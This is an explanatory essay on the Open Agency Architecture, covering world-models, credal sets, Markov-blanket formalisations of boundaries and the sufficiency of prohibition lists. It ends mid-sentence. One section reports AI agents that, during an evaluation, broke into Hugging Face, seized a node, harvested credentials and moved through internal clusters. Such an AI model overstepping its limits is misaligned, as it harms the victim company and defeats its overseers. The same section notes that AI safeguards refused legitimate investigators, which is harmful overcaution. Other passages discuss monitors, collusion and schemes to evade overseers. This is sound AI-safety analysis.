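# Boundary constraints and stakeholder bargaining in the Open Agency Architecture

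## The proposal and how a plan would pass through it

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a design for a highly capable AI system that may act only on plans mathematically proven safe relative to a formal model of the world that people have read and approved. A short list of prohibitions, built around the boundaries of people and institutions, rules out some plans, and a formal bargain among stakeholders determines which of the remaining plans the system carries out. David "davidad" Dalrymple published the design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on 20 December 2022 and labelled it an early draft.

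Both the proposal and its leadership have changed since. In April 2023 Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie expanded the sketch into a long explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*; Dalrymple proofread it and wrote much of its appendix. By February 2024 he was directing a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, and the programme's thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), recast the design as a funded research plan. A month later he added a note to the 2022 post calling it "largely outdated" and stopped using OAA as a proper name, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture in the generic sense. ARIA shifted the programme towards verification tools and cybersecurity in late 2025, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Dalrymple has since become technical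 adviser, according to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann now directs the work and wrote version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), dated May 2026.

From here on, "the proposal" means the December 2022 design with the details Kolly and Segerie added. The bargain is a working component of that version. The 2024 thesis has a "sociotechnical gate" whose stakeholders might suggest bargaining solutions, and Ammann lists bargaining among the programme's open research questions.

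### The problem, and what came from Drexler

Dalrymple's post answers a question from his earlier essay: how could people build an AI system that helps "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo? The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could build an AI able to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody could reliably stop them. Ending it takes a large intervention in the world, which Kolly and Segerie call a pivotal process. Their examples range from nanobots deployed everywhere to a very persuasive chatbot. The system therefore has to be powerful enough to change the whole world's situation, and that power also makes it dangerous.

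The OAA is a stopgap, and Dalrymple was willing to call it a compromise. He did not intend it as an AI that humanity could defer to permanently. He accepted that a more ambitious way of giving AI good values would be necessary in the long run, and said he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents. But he feared that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before that work succeeded.

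The name and many of the high-level ideas come from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older picture, a single agent holds its own goals, makes plans that may be opaque to everyone else, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to generative models, which produce many plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, most of which are discarded, and agents with budgets and schedules carry out the rest in small increments under independent monitoring. Drexler says that this divides up roles without limiting competence, so any role could go to a model of arbitrary ability.

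Dalrymple's version of the division separates three tasks, which are learning about the world and what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. He cited MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that such a separation need not reduce performance, writing that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. Drexler relies on diverse critics and bounded tasks to make imperfect alignment tolerable. Dalrymple adds a demand for proof. In the OAA, even a plan that every critic likes cannot go ahead without a certificate, which is evidence of safety that a small trusted program can check.

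### One plan from start to finish

To illustrate the order of steps, suppose a coalition of governments wants protection from engineered pandemics, and the plan that eventually emerges is a network of air sensors in transport hubs, linked to factories that can produce a vaccine within weeks.

Long before anyone has this plan, an agenda-setting system helps the human representatives agree on which outcomes are open to negotiation and which phenomena to formalise next. AI services called modellers then draft the world-model, which covers how a pathogen spreads, how air moves through a terminal, and which reactions take place in a vaccine plant. Kolly and Segerie describe the world-model as an observation function and a transition model. The observation function turns a state of the world into the partial view that a system would have of it, and the transition model gives the possible probability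 distributions over the next state. The world-model works at several scales, with chemistry modelled in the vaccine plant and only coarser processes in the terminal.

People review each change much as engineers review code. A version-control system records who approved what, where reviewers defer to one another, and where they agree to disagree. Some modellers are assigned to produce scenarios that the current model allows but an expert would find very surprising. For example, a virus that drifts steadily upwind would point to a mistake in the model.

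This review also filters what the AIs have learned. In a reply under his post, Dalrymple argued that whatever an AI learns should pass through human understanding before it has large effects on the world, and that people can discard the parts they cannot follow. He thought this was feasible for world-models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple but the best play is beyond anyone's understanding. The workflow in the 2024 thesis similarly limits the models that help write descriptions and specifications to roughly human level, while letting the systems downstream of them become strongly superhuman.

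Elicitors are the AI services that help each stakeholder express desiderata in the language of the world-model. A desideratum is a function that scores a trajectory, which is a whole sequence of states and actions. Most desiderata are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying, but a few describe what the coalition wants done. Some elicitors search for trajectories that satisfy every desideratum written so far but that people would hate. In the example, one might find a future in which the system prevents pandemics by grounding all aircraft indefinitely, and somebody would then have to write down what is wrong with it. A second version-control system keeps the desiderata consistent with the world-model, because adding a concept to the model can change what an existing desideratum means.

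Planning starts only at this point, with language models supplying the initial ideas. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, runs inside the world-model and produces policies. A policy maps the history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. Training under different weightings of the desiderata gives a range of candidates, perhaps one with dense sensors and few factories and another with sparse sensors and many factories.

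A verified simulator constructs ways each candidate could go wrong. It uses a branch-and-bound algorithm, which splits the space of possibilities into regions and dismisses a region only after proving a bound on what can happen there. If the search succeeds, the candidate receives a certificate that it meets each desideratum with a probability inside a stated interval. AI heuristics steer the search, and they might collude with the planner. Drexler convinced Dalrymple that collusion is unlikely in large, well-designed ensembles, but Dalrymple expected it to become nearly certain in a two-player contest such as debate between superintelligent systems. His safeguard is the choice of algorithm, because bad heuristics can slow the search for a proof but cannot make a false proof pass.

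The surviving candidates go to a bargaining solver, which calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy. It selects a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the selection requires a random draw, the solver uses a publicly verifiable source of randomness. Stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy, either by weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Kolly and Segerie add a round of red-teaming and interpretability work, which is the study of a network's inner workings. Dalrymple expected at least one stakeholder to insist on interpretability work even if the proof made it redundant.

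With the steps in this order, stakeholders bargain only over plans that have already cleared the prohibitions, so a majority cannot vote a forbidden plan through at the end. The prohibitions and the bargaining are less clearly separate at the beginning. Kolly and Segerie expect the desiderata themselves to conflict and say that a bargain would have to settle those conflicts too.

Finally, the chosen policy acts at a high level of abstraction, writing reward functions for narrow policies. One of these might run a fermenter while another tests filters. A separate layer of estimators combines the sensor readings into a picture of the current state, which makes tampering harder. Each narrow policy has a deadline, after which its reward turns negative unless it has shut down gracefully. Dalrymple calls this a "shutdown timer", as distinct from a shutdown button.

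The top-level policy has no settled duration. The 2022 post suggests that the founding coalition might choose some number of decades, while Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example, and a minute for the narrow policies. If the policy runs for a week, people can revert it and repeat the whole process when something turns out badly. A gap in the original list of prohibitions has much more time to cause problems if the policy runs for decades, and Kolly and Segerie thought it risky to rely on a partial solution for that long.

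### Credal sets and the worst case

The probability in a certificate depends on a model, but nobody can defend a single model for much of what the system must reason about. Dalrymple's answer is to use a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a complete set of opinions. The 2022 post often uses "infra-Bayesian", a term from Vanessa Kosoy's theory, but a footnote explains that it mostly refers to credal sets.

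Return to the vaccine factory and suppose that the violation to avoid is a leak of live virus into the neighbouring town. The coalition will tolerate a probability of at most 0.001. In one model the containment seals fail independently, and the probability of a leak is 0.0001. In another the seals share a manufacturing flaw and fail together, which gives 0.02. If *w* is the weight on the shared flaw, the averaged probability of a leak is

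(1 − *w*) × 0.0001 + *w* × 0.02.

This comes to about 0.0003 at *w* = 0.01, so the plan passes, and about 0.0021 at *w* = 0.1, so it fails. The result changes at a weight of roughly 4.5%, and the engineers don't have the data to estimate the weight that precisely. The credal set contains both models and every mixture of them. Because the expression is linear in *w*, its highest value comes from one of the two models alone. Here that value is 0.02, so the plan fails.

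A second plan is to buy seals from several suppliers. The extra joints raise the leak probability to 0.0008 if failures are independent, but if there is a shared flaw, the probability is now only 0.0009.

| Plan | Independent failures | Shared flaw | Average at *w* = 0.01 | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Several suppliers | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |

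The single-supplier plan looks more than twice as safe on average, but only the other plan meets the requirement that the probability of a violation stay within the tolerance for every distribution in the set.

Another reason to judge a plan by the worst model in the set is that a powerful search for high-scoring plans will tend to find plans whose harms an averaged model underweights. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting under the post, described the hope that for any scheme a hostile AI wants to slip past its overseers, some model in the set will expose it, and so the scheme will fail the test. Each model still contains ordinary probabilities, so a policy need not guard against every freak motion of molecules. Soares added that much of the work depends on finding sets with both properties, and that if such sets exist, there should be a toy example small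 enough to inspect. He reported that Dalrymple agreed. A later review posted beneath Kolly and Segerie's explanation found that no public prototype had appeared after two years, and named this as the main obstacle to recommending such designs to policymakers.

A credal set can include known possibilities even when nobody can assign them probabilities. But if the factory can leak by a route that appears in none of the models, the guarantee does not cover that leak, and no prototype would remove this limit.

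### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple made the plan conditional on four claims.

- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can build a world-model accurate enough to end the acute risk period and still understand all of it, in the way that they understand existing science.
- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that a human-understandable set of prohibitions is enough to make existential catastrophe unlikely, and that a system can satisfy them with high probability using attainable technology.
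- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that algorithms can prove high-confidence bounds on a trained policy's behaviour, soon enough that the parties who matter would gain by switching to this approach.
- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis holds that designers can set time limits under which high-performing agents avoid locking the world into one course.

He was "pretty confident" of the time-bound claim but considered the one about a human-readable world-model more speculative, since nobody trained MuZero's model to be interpretable. He also argued that if any of the four failed, it would fail detectably before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This argument is convincing for model-checking, where failure means that no proof is produced, but less so for the world-model and the prohibitions. If the model omits a mechanism or the list of prohibitions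 omits a harm, the certificates will still be valid, and the only defence is for the adversarial modellers and elicitors, or a human reviewer, to notice the gap in time.

### The wider family

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this kind of approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced using a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and should ideally come from collective deliberation. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world-model, which has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Without a world-model, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, such as a sentence or a motor command, and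 not to outcomes, such as whether someone gets hurt.

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The OAA's human-audited causal models fit level three on the scale for world-models, which runs from zero to five. A verifier that gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level nine of ten. The top level for specifications, level seven, is a complete formal account of everything humans want in every context, which the OAA deliberately does not aim for.

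Russell's programme for provably beneficial AI belongs to the same family, and Dalrymple acknowledged its resemblance to the OAA. The differences he named are the OAA's reliance on credal sets and its way of learning what people want. It would mainly ask them, in dialogues tied to a representation they can read, whereas Russell's approach infers preferences from behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the general approach as a research area, under the name "guaranteed safety by design", and cites the 2024 paper.

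The shared definition does not include bargaining over what the system should achieve, so that half of the OAA is Dalrymple's own addition. Every member of the family does need a specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm", the obvious concept to use in one, is vague and hard to formalise. In the OAA, the main candidate to replace it is the crossing of a boundary. A boundary is the interface through which a person or institution and the surrounding world influence each other.

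## Boundaries of people and institutions as mathematical objects

A verifier can check a plan for boundary violations only if the world-model contains variables that represent the boundaries. A definition from probability theory could cover boundaries as physically different as skin, garden fences and national borders.

### Markov blankets

Let *z* stand for the variables inside something and *s* for the variables outside it. A Markov blanket is a third set of variables, *b*, such that the inside and the outside are independent for anyone who already knows *b*:

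*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) × *p*(*z* | *b*)

If a woman is in a sealed room and her only link with the street is a telephone, her mood may still be correlated with the traffic outside, because a friend calls her to complain about the jams. But someone with a complete record of the calls would learn nothing more about her mood by looking at the traffic, so the calls form a Markov blanket.

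Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a tool for computing with networks of random variables, in which arrows represent direct dependence. A node's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later gave blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle, a theory of how organisms and other things persist. Beck and Ramstead (2025) explain in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that, on this theory, anything that counts as an object has such a boundary.

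### Critch's directed version

The AI researcher Andrew Critch adapted the idea for AI safety in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Dalrymple's optimism about the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis came largely from this work and related work by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

An ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric between inside and outside, but Critch wanted to separate perception from action. He defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. The boundary has passive features, which carry influence inward, and active features, which carry it outward. The boundary and interior together must also implement a decision-making process that maintains all of these properties.

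At each time *t*, the complete state of the world splits into four non-overlapping parts: the interior *V*ₜ, the active boundary *A*ₜ, the passive boundary *P*ₜ, and the environment *E*ₜ. The interior mainly controls the active boundary, such as the muscles of a hand, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary, such as the retina. If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect the interior only through *P*, and the interior can affect the environment only through *A*.

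Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Mut(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*. The inward and outward leaks are

Infil(φ) = Agg over *t* of Mut( (*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁) ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Agg over *t* of Mut( (*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁) ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ )

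Here φ is a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg is a way of combining the moments, such as an average or a maximum. Critch calls the resulting object an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

A lamp outside a closed room illustrates the formulas. Each minute, a fair coin decides whether the lamp is on. A screen in the room (*P*) shows the lamp's state one minute late. A minute after that, the occupant's belief about the lamp (*V*) matches what the screen showed, and a minute later the occupant's hand (*A*) writes the belief down. Infiltration is zero because all information about the lamp enters through the screen.

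Now give the occupant a brain implant that, with probability ε in any minute, bypasses the screen and sets the belief to the lamp's current state. The lamp agrees with the screen half the time, so the new belief differs from the screen with probability ε/2. Infiltration is then

*h*(ε/2) − ½ *h*(ε), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.286 − 0.234, or about 0.052 bits a minute. At ε = 1 the implant has replaced the screen, and infiltration is one bit a minute. Exfiltration is zero for every ε, because the belief affects the street only through the hand. If the implant were replaced by a scanner that broadcast the occupant's belief to the street every minute, exfiltration would be one bit a minute.

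These numbers depend on the time between readings. Without the implant and the scanner, infiltration is zero with readings every minute but one bit with readings every two minutes, although the room itself is the same. At the longer interval, the lamp's state at one reading shows up in the occupant's belief at the next, and its appearance on the screen falls between the two readings.

Critch knowingly set relativity aside and modelled time as a single sequence of steps. In a published dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple called this global clock "clearly inadequate". He preferred a partial order, which records which events can influence which others and leaves the rest unordered. In the example, a partial order would preserve the path from lamp to screen to belief however often anyone looked. Garrabrant wanted to define boundaries without depending on time at all,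 drawing on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them. Dalrymple thought that approach was even better, but harder to work out, and possibly necessary. A single clock is a practical problem for a world-model that works at several scales, because a step short enough for a nerve is far too short for a government department.

### Boundaries, moral boundaries and violations

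Low leakage establishes only a statistical boundary. *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries but is not sensibly described as an agent. Splitting the rock crosses its boundary without wronging anyone.

Which boundaries matter morally is a separate question, and Dalrymple answered it on moral grounds. In the dialogue he agreed that he meant the boundaries around moral patients, the beings whose interests count for their own sake. These are humans above all, to some degree animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions. His ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against three kinds of wrong, a division he borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity:

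- doing harm, for example by poisoning someone;
- disrespecting autonomy, for example by using the implant to choose someone's beliefs for them;
- excluding humans from cooperation, which he called the most ambitious of the three.

The third would apply to an AI that could predict people so well that it treated them as part of the environment. Dalrymple suggested that boundaries might help identify the humans as players in a cooperative game, though he had not thought much about it.

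Crossing a boundary need not violate it, even when the boundary matters morally. Critch's example is a pair of single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each has a decision rule, a function from its current *V*, *A* and *P* to probabilities for its next *V* and *A*. If Bailey's rule keeps operating and Bailey opens up in accordance with it, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Surgery on a patient who has agreed to it is a human example. But Critch's decision rule only describes how a system behaves, not whether it decides well. A blackmailer's threat enters through the victim's ears and the victim's decision rule handles it as usual, so infiltration is zero, even though most people would call the threat a violation of autonomy.

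The measure is no better at comparing physical intrusions. A commenter on the dialogue asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it becomes a violation, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in a breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. Suppose four influences each bypass the recorded boundary, leave a distinct trace inside the body, and cannot be predicted from the other recorded variables. Each influence's infiltration over an hour is then *h*(*q*), where *q* is its chance of occurring in that hour. The results below use invented but not unreasonable chances for someone in a crowded city bar.

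| Influence | Chance in the hour | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Loud noise from building works | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| Carbon dioxide from a neighbour's breath | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| Glass of wine | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| Knife | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |

The knife comes last because it is rare. If the stabbing were certain, it would contribute nothing, since an event that happens in every possible history carries no information. Scoring each event by its improbability, −log₂ *q*, would give the knife about 20 bits, but it would give the same score to an equally rare dose of a life-saving antidote. The result also depends on the choice of variables. A knife reaches the organs through the skin, so in a model that records the skin in enough detail, the stabbing arrives through the passive boundary and no longer counts as infiltration.

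To put the four in a sensible order, a specification needs facts about bodies and choices, such as tissue damage, blood alcohol, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the room, and whether the drinker knew what was in the glass. It also needs thresholds, because carbon dioxide is harmless at the levels found in a bar but can kill at the levels reached in a sealed chamber. Dalrymple's early formulation presupposes such an ordering. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, a collection of his statements, includes a tweet from August 2022 about a "night watchman" AI that would provide basic security and do nothing else. Its utility would be the minimum, over all citizens, of how badly each citizen's boundaries are violated or how far each falls short of a baseline of natural resources. Finding the worst-off citizen requires a way to compare a deafened citizen with a stabbed one, which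 a measure in bits does not provide.

### Institutions have several edges

Skin gives the human body a physical boundary, but firms, towns and states each have several possible boundaries that do not coincide. A firm's boundary could enclose the property it owns, the people it employs or the information it controls. A contractor working from home on a rented server is inside the firm under some of these definitions and outside it under others. A town might end at its municipal limit or at the edge of the area its commuters live in, and a state's boundary could follow its territory or also include its citizens abroad.

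Finding the boundary with the least leakage does not determine which boundary the specification should protect. A secretive department may leak less than the company it belongs to, and a criminal gang may leak less than a town council. Somebody has to choose, and the choice affects planning because a wider boundary around one firm leaves less room for everyone else's plans.

The commenter who asked about toxins suggested using legal boundaries. Property rights and the powers of municipalities already depend on local law, culture and custom, and vary widely. A system that matched existing legal protections would be easier to deploy than one that enforced only the norms a theory could derive objectively. Courts can also settle disputes about legal boundaries. However, the specification would inherit the law's faults, and the law may change while a plan is running. If two states claim the same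 valley, writing a single border into the world-model favors one state's claim over the other's.

Institutions also contain people, whose boundaries may need protection from the institution. A labour inspector who enters a factory against the owner's wishes crosses the firm's boundary to protect the workers' boundaries. A specification that covers both kinds of boundary has to rank them, and the law is again the easiest place to find a ranking. The commenter's other examples (when a fetus acquires its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation) show that law and custom cannot be left out even for individuals.

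### A test case: the Hugging Face intrusion

A security breach in July 2026 shows how much an institutional boundary would have to include. Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) then acknowledged that its models had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

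The intrusion began with a malicious dataset. It exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, which allowed the agents to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines. They gained control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

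In Critch's terms, the channel through which datasets arrive is part of Hugging Face's passive boundary. Outsiders control what goes into it, and the business depends on their doing so. A rule that outsiders may affect the company only through its public channels would therefore have permitted the first step. To forbid the intrusion, the specification would have had to name variables further inside:

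- who wrote the code running on each processing machine, as distinct from the data the machine reads;
- what privileges each process has on its node;
- who holds each credential, and who has permission to use it;
- what the internal datasets contain, and whether an unauthorised party has read or copied them.

Permission is the difficult part because it has no physical signature. A request made with a stolen credential can be identical to a legitimate one. Hugging Face encountered a version of this problem during its own investigation. Staff submitted the attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Counting bits would not help either, because a stolen 256-bit key amounts to at most 256 bits of exfiltration, whereas an accidental leak of one megabyte of fan-speed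 readings could amount to eight million.

Even a good list of variables would not have been enough, because a certificate does not cover a route that the world-model omits. The world-model would have had to include the two software flaws, which Hugging Face closed only after the attack. The agents also set up their command system on public services, so the specification would have had to cover other companies as well as the one they broke into.

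### Objections to blankets as boundaries

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski published an objection about movement, which he credited to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model's variables are the physical states of small regions of space and time, and a fox may run left or right depending on what it hears. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so one that encloses the fox on both possible paths also encloses a lot of empty field, and one that fits a single path misses the fox if it takes the other. Finding out which way the fox ran doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole model and not of one outcome.

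Critch's construction answers this objection because his boundary is a function of the complete state of the world, so it can pick out the temperature of the fox's skin wherever the skin is. Demski later withdrew his endorsement of the original argument, and *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* mentions three other researchers who strongly disagreed with it. But part of the objection still holds. A function that locates the fox's skin in every possible state of the world already specifies where the fox is, so blankets can test a proposed boundary, but finding one requires some other method. Demski wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He saw no fundamental reason why one could not exist, but he knew of no existing framework that would work.

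In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a more philosophical criticism. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist. In a network of variables, one must choose which node counts as internal before drawing a blanket, and a different choice gives a different blanket.

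Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's own brain can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the internal variable, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, which makes the hammer part of the patient's blanket. The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the chain of causes, because the hammer acts through a tendon, a muscle and a nerve signal, and a closer cause can always be found.

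The puzzle about the hammer doesn't arise in Critch's version, which conditions on the present state to predict the next one, so the boundary doesn't need to include other causes of a shared effect. The OAA is also compatible with much of the wider criticism, since its certificates are explicitly about a model, and a model needs only a Pearl blanket. But the criticism weakens Critch's expectation that boundaries would be easier to agree on than other preferences because their meaning is relatively objective. If two competent teams can draw different blankets around the same patient, the stakeholders have to agree on a model before they can agree on a boundary, and they will argue about that model in the review process for the world-model.

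### Finding boundaries in data

Most work on the free energy principle takes the location of the blanket as given. Beck and Ramstead instead wrote an algorithm that searches for it. The algorithm takes a record of many small elements changing over time and labels each element at each moment as object, boundary or environment. Labels can change, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings, but an element can't pass between environment and object without being labelled boundary in between. The algorithm assigns labels using a simplified model of how the three parts evolve, in which object and environment can't directly influence each other. It alternates between improving the labels and improving the model. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best-scoring result.

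They tried it on four simulated systems.

| System | Size | What the algorithm labelled as objects |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | 5 hanging balls | Usually the moving balls |
| Burning fuse | 200 positions at 800 moments | The flame |
| Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system | 1 point moving in three dimensions | The point, while it circles one side |
| Cell-like cluster of particles | Up to 11 objects allowed | 5, including versions of a membrane and a nucleus |

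The new algorithm's results for the cradle and the fuse are close to what a person would say, while an older method that used fixed labels always centred its object on the middle ball of the cradle. But the new algorithm also often gave a second answer for the cradle, in which the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Either description works for physics, but a rule against crossing the boundary would forbid different things under each.

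Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a system can be partitioned in exponentially many ways and that blankets alone cannot select one. They therefore add a preference for the simplest overall description, and they claim no metaphysical significance for the objects it picks out. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, notes that it finds whatever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean. The simplest description of an intensive-care ward might put a patient and a ventilator inside one boundary, and that may be the right boundary to protect, but for reasons other than its simplicity.

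*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The spots appear in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where they grow, divide, compete for supplies and die. Pearson collected 96,315 observations of individual spots from one long run on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points. He then measured, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), how strongly the concentration inside a spot depended on the concentration just outside.

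The dependence was initially 0.075 nats. It rose to 0.130 when Pearson took account of the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge, though it should have fallen if the flow were a blanket. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and one side can work out something about the other. Taking account of the concentrations at the edge itself reduced the dependence only to 0.061. To bring it close to zero, he needed a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius. He then drew disks of the same size where there was no spot, and these passed the test with an even thinner band.

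Pearson compared the inside and outside at single instants, whereas Critch's measures cover the change from one moment to the next. Beck and Ramstead point out that systems with a blanket in their dynamics generally do not show one in snapshots, so the failure at the spot's edge does not refute Critch's definition. The empty disks are a bigger problem, because if an arbitrary patch of chemicals can pass, a search based on screening alone will return empty patches along with the organisms. Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions that perpetuate itself would presumably exclude the patches, but neither Pearson's test nor Beck and Ramstead's algorithm checks for that.

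All of these systems are tiny simulations in which the researchers already knew what they hoped to find, and none is close in scale to a person, let alone a company. Dalrymple mainly intended people to help build the list of things the world-model contains, and did not rely on automatic detection. Boundaries would be either part of the model's basic vocabulary or an interpretation added on top. On the evidence so far, the people who review the world-model would have to draw almost all of the boundaries themselves.

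## The claim that a short list of prohibitions is enough

If people have to draw almost every boundary by hand, the OAA depends on a list of prohibitions that they can actually finish writing. That such a list exists is the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, one of the four claims on which Dalrymple made the plan conditional ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions). His exact version concerns features of finite trajectories in the world-model, each with a value somewhere between minus infinity and zero. It holds that for some set of these features, three things are true:

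1. Humans can understand the features.
2. If all the features are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
3. A system can hold the features at zero with high probability, using scientifically accessible technology.

A value of zero means that nothing of the relevant kind went wrong, and lower values mean worse violations. Kolly and Segerie pass on Dalrymple's analogy with hearing: somebody who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Written as a feature, the rule might be

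*f*(τ) = min(0, 80 − *L*(τ)),

where *L*(τ) is the loudest level, in decibels, during the trajectory τ. A string quartet that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0, and so does silence. A rock concert at 105 decibels scores −25. Because no trajectory can score above zero, a planner gains nothing by making a quiet room quieter, and quiet cannot make up for a violation on some other feature. Dalrymple's word for this approach is "de-pessimizing". The list removes the worst futures and leaves the rest unranked.

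Each premise is easy to satisfy alone. A ban on changing anything is easy to understand, but no useful system could obey it. A complete theory of human values would presumably be sufficient, but nobody could read it. The hypothesis is that one list can satisfy all three premises, although each harm added to make the list sufficient also makes it longer and harder to obey.

Dalrymple hoped to find a property, Q, that demands less than everything humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would endorse but more than not killing everyone. CEV is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The CEV principles should imply Q, and Q should imply that nobody kills everyone. If Q is respect for boundaries, the first implication is doubtful. One critic gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which would have crossed a boundary but which most people would endorse.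 If the first implication fails, the list merely forbids some good actions, which is acceptable in a temporary rule, but safety depends on the second implication.

### Grounds for each premise

A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple answered that the right concepts might turn out to be "shockingly compact", and that people already review much larger bodies of code. He said that at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. He added that AI assistants could help, but warned that their output is often untruthful and cannot replace understanding. The Google example makes "human-understandable" a weaker condition than it sounds, since a list could meet it if people in a large organisation each understood a part and nobody understood the whole. The comparison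 also favours his argument, because programmers find many of their mistakes by running the software, while the worst gaps in a list of prohibitions are too dangerous to find that way.

The main argument that a short list is enough is that its aim is limited. In a January 2023 comment, reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple called defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his current favourite goal and described it as far less ambitious than human values. *Safety First* quotes his August 2023 proposal to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few bounded tasks, to allow more time for the harder problem of CEV-style alignment.

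A commenter under that post compared the job to running a zoo. The manual on how not to kill the orangutans is probably a few hundred pages at most, and much of it would also apply to humans. The comparison supports the idea that survival is easier to specify than a good life. It also suggests that the manual guarantees little, because a zoo can follow all of it without letting the orangutans decide anything.

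The same commenter doubted that the list needs to be so short. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike, so the commenter argued that a developer with enough control to prevent extinction could also tell the system to avoid anything its language model rates as a bad idea, or at least to check before doing it. The commenter admitted that this might not withstand much optimisation. Dalrymple raises a similar concern in arguing for formal rules. He says the informal judgements that people use to evaluate outcomes are buggy and inconsistent, and he credits laws, as increasingly formal bright lines, with much of the historical reduction in bad things. A language model's ratings could still serve as an extra filter outside the proof.

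The certificate itself says nothing about whether the list is sufficient. Let *N* be the event that every feature stays near zero, *C* an existential catastrophe, and δ the certified upper limit on the probability that *N* fails. Then

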